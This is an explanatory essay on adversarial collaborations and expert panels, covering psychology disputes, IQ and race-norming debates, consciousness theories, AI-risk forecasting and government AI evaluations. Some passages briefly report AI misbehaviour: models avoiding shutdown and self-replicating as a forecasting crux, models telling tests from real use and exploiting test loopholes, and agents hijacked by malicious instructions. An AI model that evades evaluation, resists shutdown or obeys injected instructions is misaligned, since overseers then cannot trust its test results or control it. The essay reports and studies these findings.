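In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents plan one study together. Each side writes down what it expects, and they agree on a test and on what each possible result would mean. They usually appoint an arbiter to settle arguments and look after the data. They publish a single paper, which also records any remaining disagreements.

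### From goal setting to Kahneman's protocol

In the 1980s the psychologists Miriam Erez and Gary Latham had conflicting results on whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. Erez had found that they did, while Latham had found that assigned goals worked just as well. They designed a series of experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator, and published them in 1988. Much of the conflict came from the instructions. Erez's experimenters had told people their goal, whereas Latham's had also explained the reasons for it.

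Daniel Kahneman, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on judgment, arrived at the same idea without knowing about this study. He disliked the usual exchange of critique and reply, in which "hardly anyone ever admits an error" (quoted by Clark and Ferguson in *Adversarial Collaborations*). Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, presented adversarial collaboration as a new method. Four months later, in an *Erratum* (2001) in the same journal, they conceded that Locke had told them it was not new, and apologised to all three of their predecessors.

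Their protocol is still useful because its rules address the ways such projects go wrong. Opponents should look for results that would change their minds at least somewhat, and say beforehand how they would interpret an unexpected result. The arbiter keeps a record of this, since people later disagree about what they predicted. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may add one experiment after seeing the results. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate.

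### The Linda experiments

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller)

Kahneman thought people made this mistake, the conjunction effect, because Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller. Other psychologists had found that the mistake often disappeared when researchers asked how many women out of 100 or 200 fitted each description. Kahneman and Tversky replied that the mistake returned if each person saw only one of the two descriptions.

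Ralph Hertwig suspected that people might read "bank tellers and active feminists" as all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, just as inviting "friends and colleagues" to a party means inviting both groups. In his own experiment, people estimated that 132 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". When he changed the phrase to "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the second estimate fell to 125.

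Kahneman accepted that "who are" would remove the effect, but thought it would do so by pointing people to the right answer. Hertwig predicted that a third wording, "bank tellers and are feminists", would also remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. In each experiment, different groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. In two of the experiments, they also made estimates for unrelated "filler" categories, such as high school teachers.

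| Description | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no filler | Experiment 3: five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

In the first experiment, "and are" produced the effect, as Kahneman had predicted, but so did "who are", which neither man had expected. A parallel story about a man named James produced no effect with any wording. Hertwig used his extra experiment to remove the fillers, and the results then matched his original predictions. Kahneman used his to add more fillers and have students rank the categories first. The effect returned for "and are", this time for James as well.

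Kahneman concluded that the first and third experiments had refuted Hertwig's explanation, though he called the second "a complete surprise". Hertwig thought ambiguity still explained the second. He also noticed that the "and are" estimate had hardly changed between the second and third experiments, while the estimate for plain bank tellers had fallen by a third. The fillers might have produced the effect by lowering that estimate. This comparison is rough because the students came from different universities.

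Neither man gave up his theory, but Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions overrode it. They also agreed that people judge differently when they have something to compare, which had not been part of the original dispute. In 2021, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, repeated the work. The results for the Linda problem supported Kahneman but not Hertwig's explanation. But the James problem again showed no effect, and FORRT's replication database entry, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, records the outcome as mixed.

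### What participants report

The best evidence on how adversarial collaborations usually go comes from Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects and heard back from 29, who had worked on 13 of those projects.

Most participants said the work was harder than an ordinary project, mainly because they had to justify every choice of method to someone who disagreed. They most often reported no personal conflict. Arbiters may have helped, since some had moved the two sides into separate email threads or paused heated meetings. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which condition was which. Most participants rated the result above their other work, and nobody rated it below. Of the 29, 27 would do it again, although nine of those had reservations.

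About a third said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, a quarter said neither had, and the rest said it was complicated. One participant said that people rarely change their minds and "just open them a little wider". Nobody said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their beliefs enough.

These answers probably make the method look better than it is. All 29 came from projects that had been published or were nearly finished. Isch and colleagues had found one failed project, whose members published separately, and others may have collapsed without leaving a record. Two of the three researchers, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, also run an organisation that arranges adversarial collaborations. The researchers acknowledge the bias in their sample and the weakness of self-reports. The survey is good evidence that opponents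 who finish a project tend to value it, but it can't show how often opponents finish.

Ferguson, a psychologist who has taken part in a couple of adversarial collaborations, doubts that many bitter opponents would start one. He writes that in some fields researchers have "worked hard to destroy each other", and that collaboration works best between people who like each other and don't mind being wrong. The survey only partly supports this, because some participants had been close colleagues and others hardly knew their opponent's work.

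### IQ and racial attitudes

Isch and colleagues list 17 published adversarial collaborations, none of which concerns the heritability of IQ, group differences in scores or bias in mental tests. Their search dates from 2022 and would have missed projects that were not labelled adversarial collaborations. Still, the method seems to have played little or no part in these disputes, which are among the longest in psychology.

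Adversarial collaboration would suit some disputes over intelligence better than others. Researchers who trust twin studies and those who trust DNA studies could agree on a long, reliable IQ test and a sample of siblings, and state in advance the heritability each side expects. Both camps declared victory after the large genome study of 2025. That would have been harder if they had exchanged predictions first. The cause of the IQ gap between Black and white Americans is much less suitable, because nobody can design a decisive test while the two groups live in different conditions. The encyclopedia article *Adversarial collaboration* reports Tetlock's view that the method offers most in the "murky middle", where conditions for testing a theory are poor but not hopeless.

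The closest comparable project concerns racial prejudice. People taking the Implicit Association Test, the best-known indirect measure, sort faces and words as fast as they can. If they are quicker when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do, the test registers a preference for white people. Supporters think this reveals automatic attitudes that people can't or won't report. Critics doubt that the scores predict behavior.

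In *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, Axt and colleagues (2026) brought together supporters and critics of indirect measures to test 2,114 white Americans. They compared how well indirect measures and direct questions about racial attitudes explained discriminatory behaviour in established laboratory tasks, and repeated the analysis in many reasonable ways. The direct questions explained about 45% of the variation in behaviour, and the indirect measures explained an additional 2.5% or so.

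The collaborators agreed that these numbers can be interpreted optimistically or pessimistically. An effect of 2.5% could matter across millions of decisions, but it is a poor basis for judging an individual. They also agreed that the next study should look at organisations where people are accountable for their decisions. That is some progress, because a critic who signed the paper can't easily say that the measures predict nothing, and a supporter can't say that they predict better than asking people.

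Other critics did not accept the result. *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), published on Ulrich Schimmack's site Replication Index, complains that the team included no critic trained in psychometrics and built its model on assumptions that such a critic had already challenged. Schimmack is that critic, so he is not neutral about who should have been invited, but his objection to the model deserves an answer. The model treats implicit and explicit attitudes as two separate things with a correlation of 0.41. Feraco reanalysed the data in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of ratial attitudes* and argues that a second measure can appear to add something even if both measures reflect the same attitude.

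As a rough calculation, suppose that each person has only one racial attitude, and that it accounts for 66% of the variation in answers to direct questions, 26% in indirect scores and 69% in behaviour. The two measures would then correlate at √(0.66 × 0.26), or 0.41. The direct questions alone would explain 0.66 × 0.69, or about 45%, of the variation in behaviour. Because those questions capture the attitude imperfectly, the indirect measures would still add 2.5 percentage points. So a theory with no separate implicit attitude can produce figures very close to the published ones. The collaboration largely settled how much the indirect measures add to prediction, but left open what they measure.

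Opponents can also improve a study before it begins. In Times Higher Education's *Adversarial collaboration makes feuding scholars work together*, Clark described a project on whether conservatives are more closed-minded than liberals. After a more conservative researcher joined, the team realised that the usual questions and scales were slanted against conservatives and overhauled them. A team of political allies might have used the old scales without noticing the slant.

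### Two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious adversarial collaboration so far tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. In integrated information theory, consciousness is a certain kind of integrated causal structure, which the theory's supporters locate mainly towards the back of the brain.

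Leading supporters of workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed on conflicting predictions, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiments. They showed 256 people faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while recording their brain activity with three techniques. Workspace theorists expected a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture disappeared. Integrated information theorists expected areas at the back to stay synchronised for as long as it was visible.

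The team announced its first results in June 2023 and published the full study in *Nature* in April 2025. The burst was mostly absent, and so was the lasting synchronisation. Each theory also had some successes, and neither camp gave up its theory. For example, activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture was shown, and the front held some information about what people saw.

The dispute worsened in September 2023, when 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated the theory as a leading one that had passed a test, and argued that the experiments had not tested its central claims.

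The letter exposed two weaknesses in the method. An agreement binds only the people who make it, and most of the signatories had not taken part. Also, a theory this abstract does not predict activity in a particular brain area by itself. Its supporters have to add assumptions about where and when to look:

theory + assumptions about the brain → prediction

The theory's supporters can blame a failed prediction on the assumptions and keep the theory, while critics can say that a successful one supports only the assumptions. Both sides can limit this by stating which assumptions they would give up first, but outsiders can still choose differently. The collaboration did get both camps to report failures that they might have explained away in their own papers, though it couldn't settle what others should conclude from those failures.

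### Forecasting catastrophe

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute applied the method to a dispute about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement.

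Participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. The typical sceptic worked 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. The median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%, but half of the six who lowered their estimates credited new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the estimates moved so little, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

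Participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. A good crux has to fit each person's existing forecast:

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of the catastrophe at 25% and the chance that the answer to the question will be yes at 20%. A yes would lower their estimate of the catastrophe to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%, so the average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is still 25%. A question like this is about 5 to 10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe happens. At least half of the people in each group had a question at least that informative.

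One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group would worry less if nobody had found this by 2030, and the sceptics would worry more if somebody had. Yet a typical pair of opponents expected the answer to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points between them by only 1.2 points. Progress on many ordinary AI capabilities, which takes up much of the public argument, was not a strong crux.

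The opponents agreed on more than a reader would expect from their headline numbers. Both groups put the chance of AI surpassing people at most economically important mental work by 2100 at about 90%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045.

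The study involved 22 hand-picked people, so it can't show what would persuade anyone else. But it produced a written record of how much each person said a particular finding should change their views, which ordinary debate rarely does. In 2030, anyone can use that record to check whether the finding changed their views as they said it should.

### A joint statement on AI progress

In April 2025, *AI 2027* described AI improving so fast that it soon transformed the world. That month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that its effects would spread gradually, as those of electricity had. Some authors from each side then spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find hardly any. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who also attended, drafted a statement of what they agreed on, and both sides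 revised it until they could sign it.

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, predicts that AI systems will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly by 2027 or 2028. Both sides also thought that in 2029 AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website. They agreed that benchmark scores exaggerate how useful a system is, but disagreed about how much. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, said that even superhuman scores on SWE-bench would not mean AI could start replacing software engineers. The *AI 2027* team considered some benchmarks, including METR's HCAST tasks, important evidence of how close AI was to automating AI research.

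This was a joint statement rather than a full adversarial collaboration, because nobody ran a test. The two sides promised to keep working on measures that would show which future was arriving. At least one prediction they shared was wrong. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by late 2026 AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics. When opponents agree on a prediction, readers have good reason to think neither side slanted it, but both can still be wrong.

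### A protocol for benchmark gains

The remaining disagreement can be properly tested. It also affects METR's time horizon measure, whose critics doubt that gains on tidy tasks carry over to real work. The following design is a sketch, and the opponents would have to negotiate the numbers.

Suppose an older model passes 40% of the tasks on a programming benchmark and a newer one passes 70%. The arbiter collects 600 new jobs from working software projects, about the same length as the benchmark tasks and too recent for either model to have seen. Both models attempt every job with the same tools and budget. Each project's maintainers then decide whether they would accept each resulting change, without knowing who or what wrote it. The arbiter also mixes in 200 changes written by people, which helps hide the source of each change and shows how often maintainers reject human work.

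Each side commits to a prediction that could prove wrong. Those who trust benchmarks predict that at least 70% of the benchmark gain will carry over, so the newer model's acceptance rate will be at least 21 points higher. The sceptics predict that at most 30% of the gain, or 9 points, will carry over. With 600 jobs, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 5 points. It would be smaller if both models tended to succeed on the same jobs, and larger if jobs from the same project resembled one another.

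| Gain on real jobs | "At least 21 points" | "At most 9 points" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Refuted | Survives |
| 15 points | Refuted | Refuted |
| 25 points | Survives | Refuted |

A gain of 15 points would be awkward for both sides, so the two groups should say beforehand what they would conclude from it. They should also record in advance any reasons they might give for discounting an unfavourable result. For example, if the sceptics think maintainers will accept sloppy changes, the arbiter can check two months later which changes the projects had to undo.

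Following Kahneman's protocol, each side could then add one study. Kapoor and Narayanan might choose projects that last for weeks and change direction halfway through, since isolated jobs are only part of what a software engineer does. The *AI 2027* side might choose AI research, because its forecast depends on automating that work. If each review took half an hour, the main study would need 700 hours of maintainers' time. Somebody other than the companies that built the models would have to pay for it.

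The arbiter should set a deadline of a few months so that the result comes out before newer models make it look dated. The arbiter should also announce the project before it starts, so that people know it existed even if it collapses. Critics outside the project will be free to reject the result, as they were in the disputes over consciousness and racial attitudes. The arbiter could publish the plan and invite them to object before testing begins, so that readers can tell which objections came before the result.

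## Expert panels and signed statements

An adversarial collaboration answers one question with a new study, but politicians and journalists usually want to know what a whole field has found. They therefore turn to experts who summarise the existing research. Those experts may sign a statement someone else wrote, or sit on a panel and write their own. Psychologists did both within a year and a half of the publication of *The Bell Curve*.

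### Two responses to *The Bell Curve*

Linda Gottfredson, a professor at the University of Delaware, thought press coverage of the book was badly misinforming the public about intelligence. She offered the Wall Street Journal an essay. An editor, David Brooks, turned it down but said he would consider a short statement signed by 10 to 15 experts if it arrived within two weeks.

Gottfredson drafted the statement, which made 25 numbered points, and asked half a dozen leading researchers to check it. She then faxed it to professors she had found mainly through psychology's lists of distinguished members, the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence*, and books and journals on the subject. They could sign or decline, but not change the text.

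The Wall Street Journal printed the statement on 13 December 1994 with 52 signatures. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) later reprinted it with an unusually frank account of how Gottfredson had collected them. She sent 131 invitations and received 100 answers by the deadline. Of the 48 people who declined, 7 said the statement did not represent the mainstream, 11 did not know whether it did, and 30 had other reasons. Among the 27 who explained their refusal, 11 disagreed with at least some of the content, 6 disliked the format or the newspaper, and 10 feared for their jobs or funding, did not want to be associated with the statement or its signatories, or preferred not to sign "at this time".

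These figures show that the statement had substantial support, but not how much of the field agreed with it. Gottfredson chose whom to ask, and relying on the editorial board of *Intelligence* probably favoured researchers who thought well of IQ tests. But some people who agreed with her were afraid to sign.

The American Psychological Association (APA) worked more slowly. In November 1994 its scientific board voted unanimously for a task force to write a report "that all sides could use as a basis for discussion". The board appointed one of its members, Ulric Neisser, as chair. Three other APA bodies, including one concerned with the public interest, each nominated a member, and the APA consulted widely to find the rest. The 11 members included Thomas Bouchard, known for studying twins reared apart, and Wade Boykin, who argued that American schools conflicted with aspects of African American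 culture. They met twice, revised one another's drafts and settled disputes by discussion until all 11 supported the text. Neisser and colleagues published it in February 1996 as *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns*.

| Subject | 1994 statement | 1996 task force |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability of IQ | 0.4 to 0.8, with most estimates giving genes a bigger role than environment | About 0.45 in childhood and 0.75 by late adolescence, from samples with few very poor families |
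| Bias in the tests | None against native-born English speakers | None in predicting school performance |
| Is the gap between Black and white Americans narrowing? | No persuasive evidence | Possibly, but not yet established |
| Cause of the gap | No definitive answer; most experts think environment matters, and genes could be involved | Unknown; little direct support for cultural explanations and none for a genetic one |
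| Policy | The research neither dictates nor rules out any policy | No recommendations except more research and calmer debate |

The two texts hardly contradict each other, and three people (Bouchard, John Loehlin and Robert Perloff) put their names to both, but they would leave a reader with different impressions. Gottfredson wrote that genes "could be involved too" in the gap, without describing any evidence. Neisser and colleagues described the little evidence there was. A study of children fathered by American soldiers in Germany after the Second World War found no difference in average IQ between those with Black fathers and those with white fathers. Other researchers used blood groups to estimate Black Americans' degree of African ancestry and found no significant correlation with IQ. These studies were old and had weaknesses, but describing them gave readers a better idea of why the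 task force saw no support for a genetic explanation.

The task force was also more careful about what psychologists didn't know. It closed with seven open problems, such as how genes affect intelligence, which parts of schooling matter, and why average scores were rising. It said that whether high heritability among white people makes a genetic gap between groups more plausible depended on how different the lives of Black and white Americans were, and that this was a "personal judgment". Gottfredson's statement also listed some unknowns, such as how to raise low IQs permanently. But three of its points included the phrase "no one claims", which made them read like replies to critics.

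People on both sides accepted the task force as an authority. *Does IQ Matter?* (Chabris, 1998) is an exchange of letters in the magazine Commentary about an article in which Chabris had defended *The Bell Curve* and claimed that the task force backed all of the book's main claims. The sociologist Claude Fischer, who had co-written a book against *The Bell Curve*, disputed this by quoting the task force's passages on how schooling changes test scores and on the lack of evidence for a genetic gap. Three Edinburgh psychologists who study intelligence called the same report "authoritative and disinterested" and cited its findings that differences in intelligence are stable and moderately heritable. Gottfredson wrote that the report reinforced her own statement.

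A shared report like the task force's is better than having each side cite its own experts, because readers can check quotations against one text. But the report did little to settle the argument over the book, since people could quote whichever findings suited them. It also went out of date. Kaufman (2012), in *STUDY ALERT*, recommended an update by seven researchers, only one of whom, Diane Halpern, had served on the original task force.

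### A job test scored by race

Neisser's task force could avoid recommending policies because the APA had asked only for a survey of the science. A few years earlier, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, had the harder task of advising whether the federal government should adjust job applicants' test scores by race.

The Labor Department's General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) measured reasoning, numerical and motor skills. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*, about 30 state agencies used it to assess some 600,000 applicants a year. On average, Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. If the agencies had referred only the highest scorers to employers, they would have referred few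 Black or Hispanic applicants.

In the early 1980s the department therefore began encouraging states to rank applicants only against their own group (Black, Hispanic or "other"). In *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, Gottfredson gives an example from one family of skilled jobs, where a raw score of 300 became the 79th percentile for a Black applicant, the 62nd for a Hispanic applicant and the 38th for anyone else.

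The agencies did not explain this to applicants. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991) describes Larry Holman, who took the test in Virginia in 1989 after his factory in Iowa closed. According to a handout he received, a score of 50 would mean he had done better than 49% of test-takers nationwide. But the agency had compared him only with his own group.

The Justice Department objected in 1986 that the practice was illegal discrimination. The two departments agreed that the Labor Department would stop expanding the system until a National Research Council committee had examined it.

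In 1989, the committee estimated in *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of its National Academies report, that GATB scores correlated at about 0.3 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. At that level, someone at the 16th percentile on the test would on average be at the 38th percentile in those ratings. The test did not underestimate Black workers' performance as a group, and if anything slightly overestimated it, so it was not biased against them by the definition most psychometricians use.

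But an unbiased test can reject a larger share of one group's capable workers. The committee illustrated this with a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who already had jobs. It divided them into good and poor workers by their supervisors' ratings, and chose an arbitrary pass mark for the test.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
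| Poor workers who passed the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| People who failed the test but were good workers | 11 of 22 (50%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| People who passed the test but were poor workers | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

If the agency had used this pass mark to choose whom to refer, a good Black carpenter would have been more than three times as likely as a good white one to miss out, which makes the test look unfair to Black workers. But it is also true that an employer who hired only people who passed would have found more poor workers among the Black carpenters than among the white ones, so by that standard the test was too generous to Black applicants.

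The committee then calculated the adjustment that would give equally good workers the same chance in every group. Suppose the average test scores of two groups differ by *m* standard deviations and the test correlates with job performance at *r* in both. The gap in test scores then predicts a gap in performance of *rm*. That gap in performance in turn accounts for *r* × *rm*, or *r*²*m*, of the gap in scores. The rest remains even between people who do the job equally well, so the adjustment is:

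points to add = *m* − *r*²*m* = (1 − *r*²)*m*

With a correlation of 0.3 and a gap of one standard deviation, the agency should add 0.91 standard deviations to each score in the lower-scoring group. This is almost the same as ranking people within their own group, which removes the whole gap. The adjustment is so large because the test is poor. With a correlation of 0.9 it would fall to 0.19, and a perfect test would need none.

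If the agency referred the top 20% of white applicants by raw score, it would refer only about 4% of Black applicants. Ranking applicants within each racial group would raise that to 20%, and the committee thought this would make the test only slightly less useful to employers. In its two scenarios, the correlation between scores and job performance fell from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23 to 0.18. The test's benefit is roughly proportional to that correlation, so employers would lose between a tenth and a fifth of that benefit.

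For these reasons, the committee recommended continuing to adjust scores, but it called not telling applicants "deceptive". It proposed naming the comparison group and giving employers each applicant's estimated chance of being an above-average worker. It also suggested referring everyone who qualified by either the raw or the adjusted score, so that no white applicant would lose a referral, though they would still face more competition for each job.

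### The objection to adjusting scores

Gottfredson, who wrote the 1994 statement, was also one of the sharpest critics of the adjustment. She objected that the committee had called its conclusion scientific when it had simply decided that one kind of mistake mattered more than the other. She did not dispute that a larger share of good Black workers would fail the test.

She used the carpenters to show what the committee had left out. If the agency raised the Black carpenters' scores enough to give good workers of both races about the same chance of passing, only two good Black carpenters would fail instead of eight, but the number of poor Black workers who passed would rise from five to 17. The test would classify 26 of the 45 Black carpenters correctly, down from 32, and 17 of the 31 who passed would be poor workers. Black carpenters would make up 31 of the 100 people who passed, but 17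 of the 26 poor workers among them. The figures are a simulation based on one small study, but they do show a loss of accuracy that isn't apparent from the committee's small drop in correlation.

Gottfredson also argued that the remedy helped the wrong people. The committee was worried about capable workers with low scores, but the agency would raise every Black and Hispanic score, and those who already scored well would get the jobs first. The remedy would not help a capable white applicant with a low score, even though the committee had pointed out that the test made the same mistakes about low scorers of every race. The committee could reply that a fair chance for a group is a reasonable aim even if some individuals miss out, but that is a moral argument.

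She also made the technical criticism that the committee had underestimated the GATB's correlation with job performance. The size of the adjustment depends little on this correlation. Even if the true value were 0.5, the formula would still remove 75% of the gap. Better estimates would have changed the size of the adjustment, but they could not have settled whether to adjust scores at all.

The committee knew it could not settle the question with statistics. In the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, it set out the moral arguments on both sides. Opponents of racial preferences held that the law should treat people as individuals, and that preferring one applicant because of race wrongs another who did nothing to deserve it. Supporters replied that centuries of slavery and segregation had disadvantaged Black Americans as a group, so treating everyone alike from now on would preserve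 the disadvantage. But the committee also wrote that the test's errors provided "scientific grounds" for the adjustment, which critics could easily attack.

Congress did not defer to the committee. Taylor's *Rigging Test Scores By Race* reports that the House Judiciary Committee at first rejected a ban on adjusting scores, voting 21 to 13 along party lines in March 1991. But Republicans were already attacking the Democrats' civil rights bill as a means of imposing racial quotas, and as the practice became better known, the bill's sponsors agreed to include a ban. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it illegal to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

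The ban decided what employers could do with scores, but under *Griggs* they still had to justify any test that excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. Some psychologists soon proposed "banding", which treats scores as equal unless they differ by more than measurement error would explain. For a 95% margin, the width of a band in standard deviations is:

1.96 × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

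The Wonderlic, a widely used employment test, has a reliability of 0.88, which gives a band of 0.96 standard deviations. The average gap between Black and white test-takers is 0.97 standard deviations. An employer who chose minority applicants first within each band could therefore remove much of the gap's effect without changing any scores. Gottfredson called this a technical pretext for racial preferences. Her objection is strongest when employers use race to choose within the band. An employer choosing between two people will on average do better by picking the higher scorer, even though margins of error are real, as the death penalty cases show.

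### Publishing disagreements about genetics

In 2023 the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, published *Wrestling with Social and Behavioral Genomics*, about research on how genes relate to outcomes such as education and income. Its 19 authors included scientists who do this research, such as Daniel Benjamin and Paige Harden, and critics of it, such as the psychologist Eric Turkheimer and the historian Nathaniel Comfort.

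The group agreed that studies comparing racial or ethnic groups on sensitive traits need a "compelling justification" before anyone conducts, funds or publishes them, and that such studies must at least be capable of producing scientifically valid results. Some members thought this was not enough and would also require the likely benefits to society to outweigh the risks. The group printed this disagreement instead of finding vague wording that everyone could accept.

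This is useful to a funding agency, which can cite the whole group when it rejects a study with a hopeless design, but only some of the members when it rejects a sound study because the results might cause harm. The National Research Council's committee could have separated its conclusions about the GATB similarly. Its critics agreed with the committee that the test did not underestimate Black workers, and they could have accepted that finding without accepting the recommendation.

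### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments in Britain. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the UN, nominated people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the text. Britain's AI Security Institute, which itself tests models, provides the administrative staff.

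The writers describe where researchers disagree and make no specific policy recommendations. Members of Neisser's task force all had to support its final text, but these contributors do not. Under a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. A group this large could hardly agree on every sentence, but a reader can't tell whether a particular conclusion had nearly everyone's support or only the drafters'.

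In the 2026 edition, Bengio and his colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. They add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so an evaluator could miss a dangerous ability. People with opposite views on AI can use this finding, as opposing sides in the intelligence debate used the APA report. Someone worried about catastrophe can argue that tests miss dangers, and a sceptic can argue that impressive scores exaggerate what models can do.

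The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, backed the first edition of the main international summary of the evidence on AI risks but declined to back the second. It may have objected to the contents, or the decision may have been part of its wider withdrawal from international bodies.

The way the report chooses its experts may also limit how widely it is accepted. Governments nominate experts, which ensures a range of countries but not a range of opinions about AI. The APA looked for people who disagreed about intelligence. Bengio has publicly supported slowing AI development, so people who think the dangers are exaggerated have a reason to distrust his choice of writers, even if the writing is fair. They would have less reason for distrust if a co-chair known for doubting those dangers had an equal say over the text.

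### What goes with wider acceptance

| Document | Who chose the experts | How it treated disagreement | Policy advice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 statement | Its author | Experts could only sign or decline | None | Supporters cited it as the consensus, but some who agreed would not sign |
| 1996 task force | The APA, after consulting several of its bodies | Members revised the text until all supported it | None | Both sides cited it |
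| GATB report, 1989 | The National Research Council | It set out both moral arguments, then chose one | Keep adjusting scores | Congress banned the practice |
| AI Safety Report, 2026 | Governments nominated the advisory panel | The writers described disputes but had the final say | None | Many governments backed it, but the United States did not |

Choosing panel members with differing views seems to help most. Although Fischer and the Edinburgh psychologists had little in common, neither could easily dismiss a text that both Bouchard and Boykin had approved. Stating what nobody knows probably helps too, because it gives people on the losing side of one question some hope that later research will support them. It also makes a summary harder to exaggerate, although Chabris still exaggerated this one.

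The value of keeping facts apart from policy is harder to judge. The task force gave no policy advice and won wide acceptance, while the GATB committee recommended a practice that Congress soon made illegal. But the GATB committee's conclusions affected actual jobs, so people had much more to gain or lose from them. Four cases this different can't show which feature mattered, and the AI Safety Report lost American support even though it avoided policy advice.

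A panel setting a threshold for dangerous AI capabilities would face a trade-off, because a strict threshold would hold back some harmless models and a lenient one would let through some dangerous ones. The panel could estimate how many mistakes of each kind a threshold would cause, publish both estimates with their margins of error, and name the members who disputed them. Legislators would then have to say openly which kind of mistake they would rather risk.

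## Governments as evaluators

Panels summarise other people's research, but a government can also test AI models itself. Unlike an AI company, it doesn't sell the models, and it can bring in experts who handle classified information. However, it may want a particular result, especially when it compares its own country's companies with those of a rival country.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST within the Commerce Department, is the US government's main office for testing advanced AI. Its best-known evaluations compare American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download and run its models.

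### The September 2025 report

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model won on almost every capability test. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

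CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This tests how a model tends to behave, so it isn't a capability evaluation. CAISI ran the test because the White House's AI Action Plan called for evaluating Chinese models for alignment with party "talking points and censorship" (quoted in NIST, 2026).

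"Four times as many" could mean 4% against 1% or 40% against 10%. In December 2025 CAISI published a more informative figure from its November test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI asked politically sensitive questions and calculated the average percentage of party talking points that the answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. A business using the model in Chinese would therefore have more reason to worry than one using it in English. The instruction also covers only one government's propaganda, so even an accurate count would not show whether American models repeat Washington's claims.

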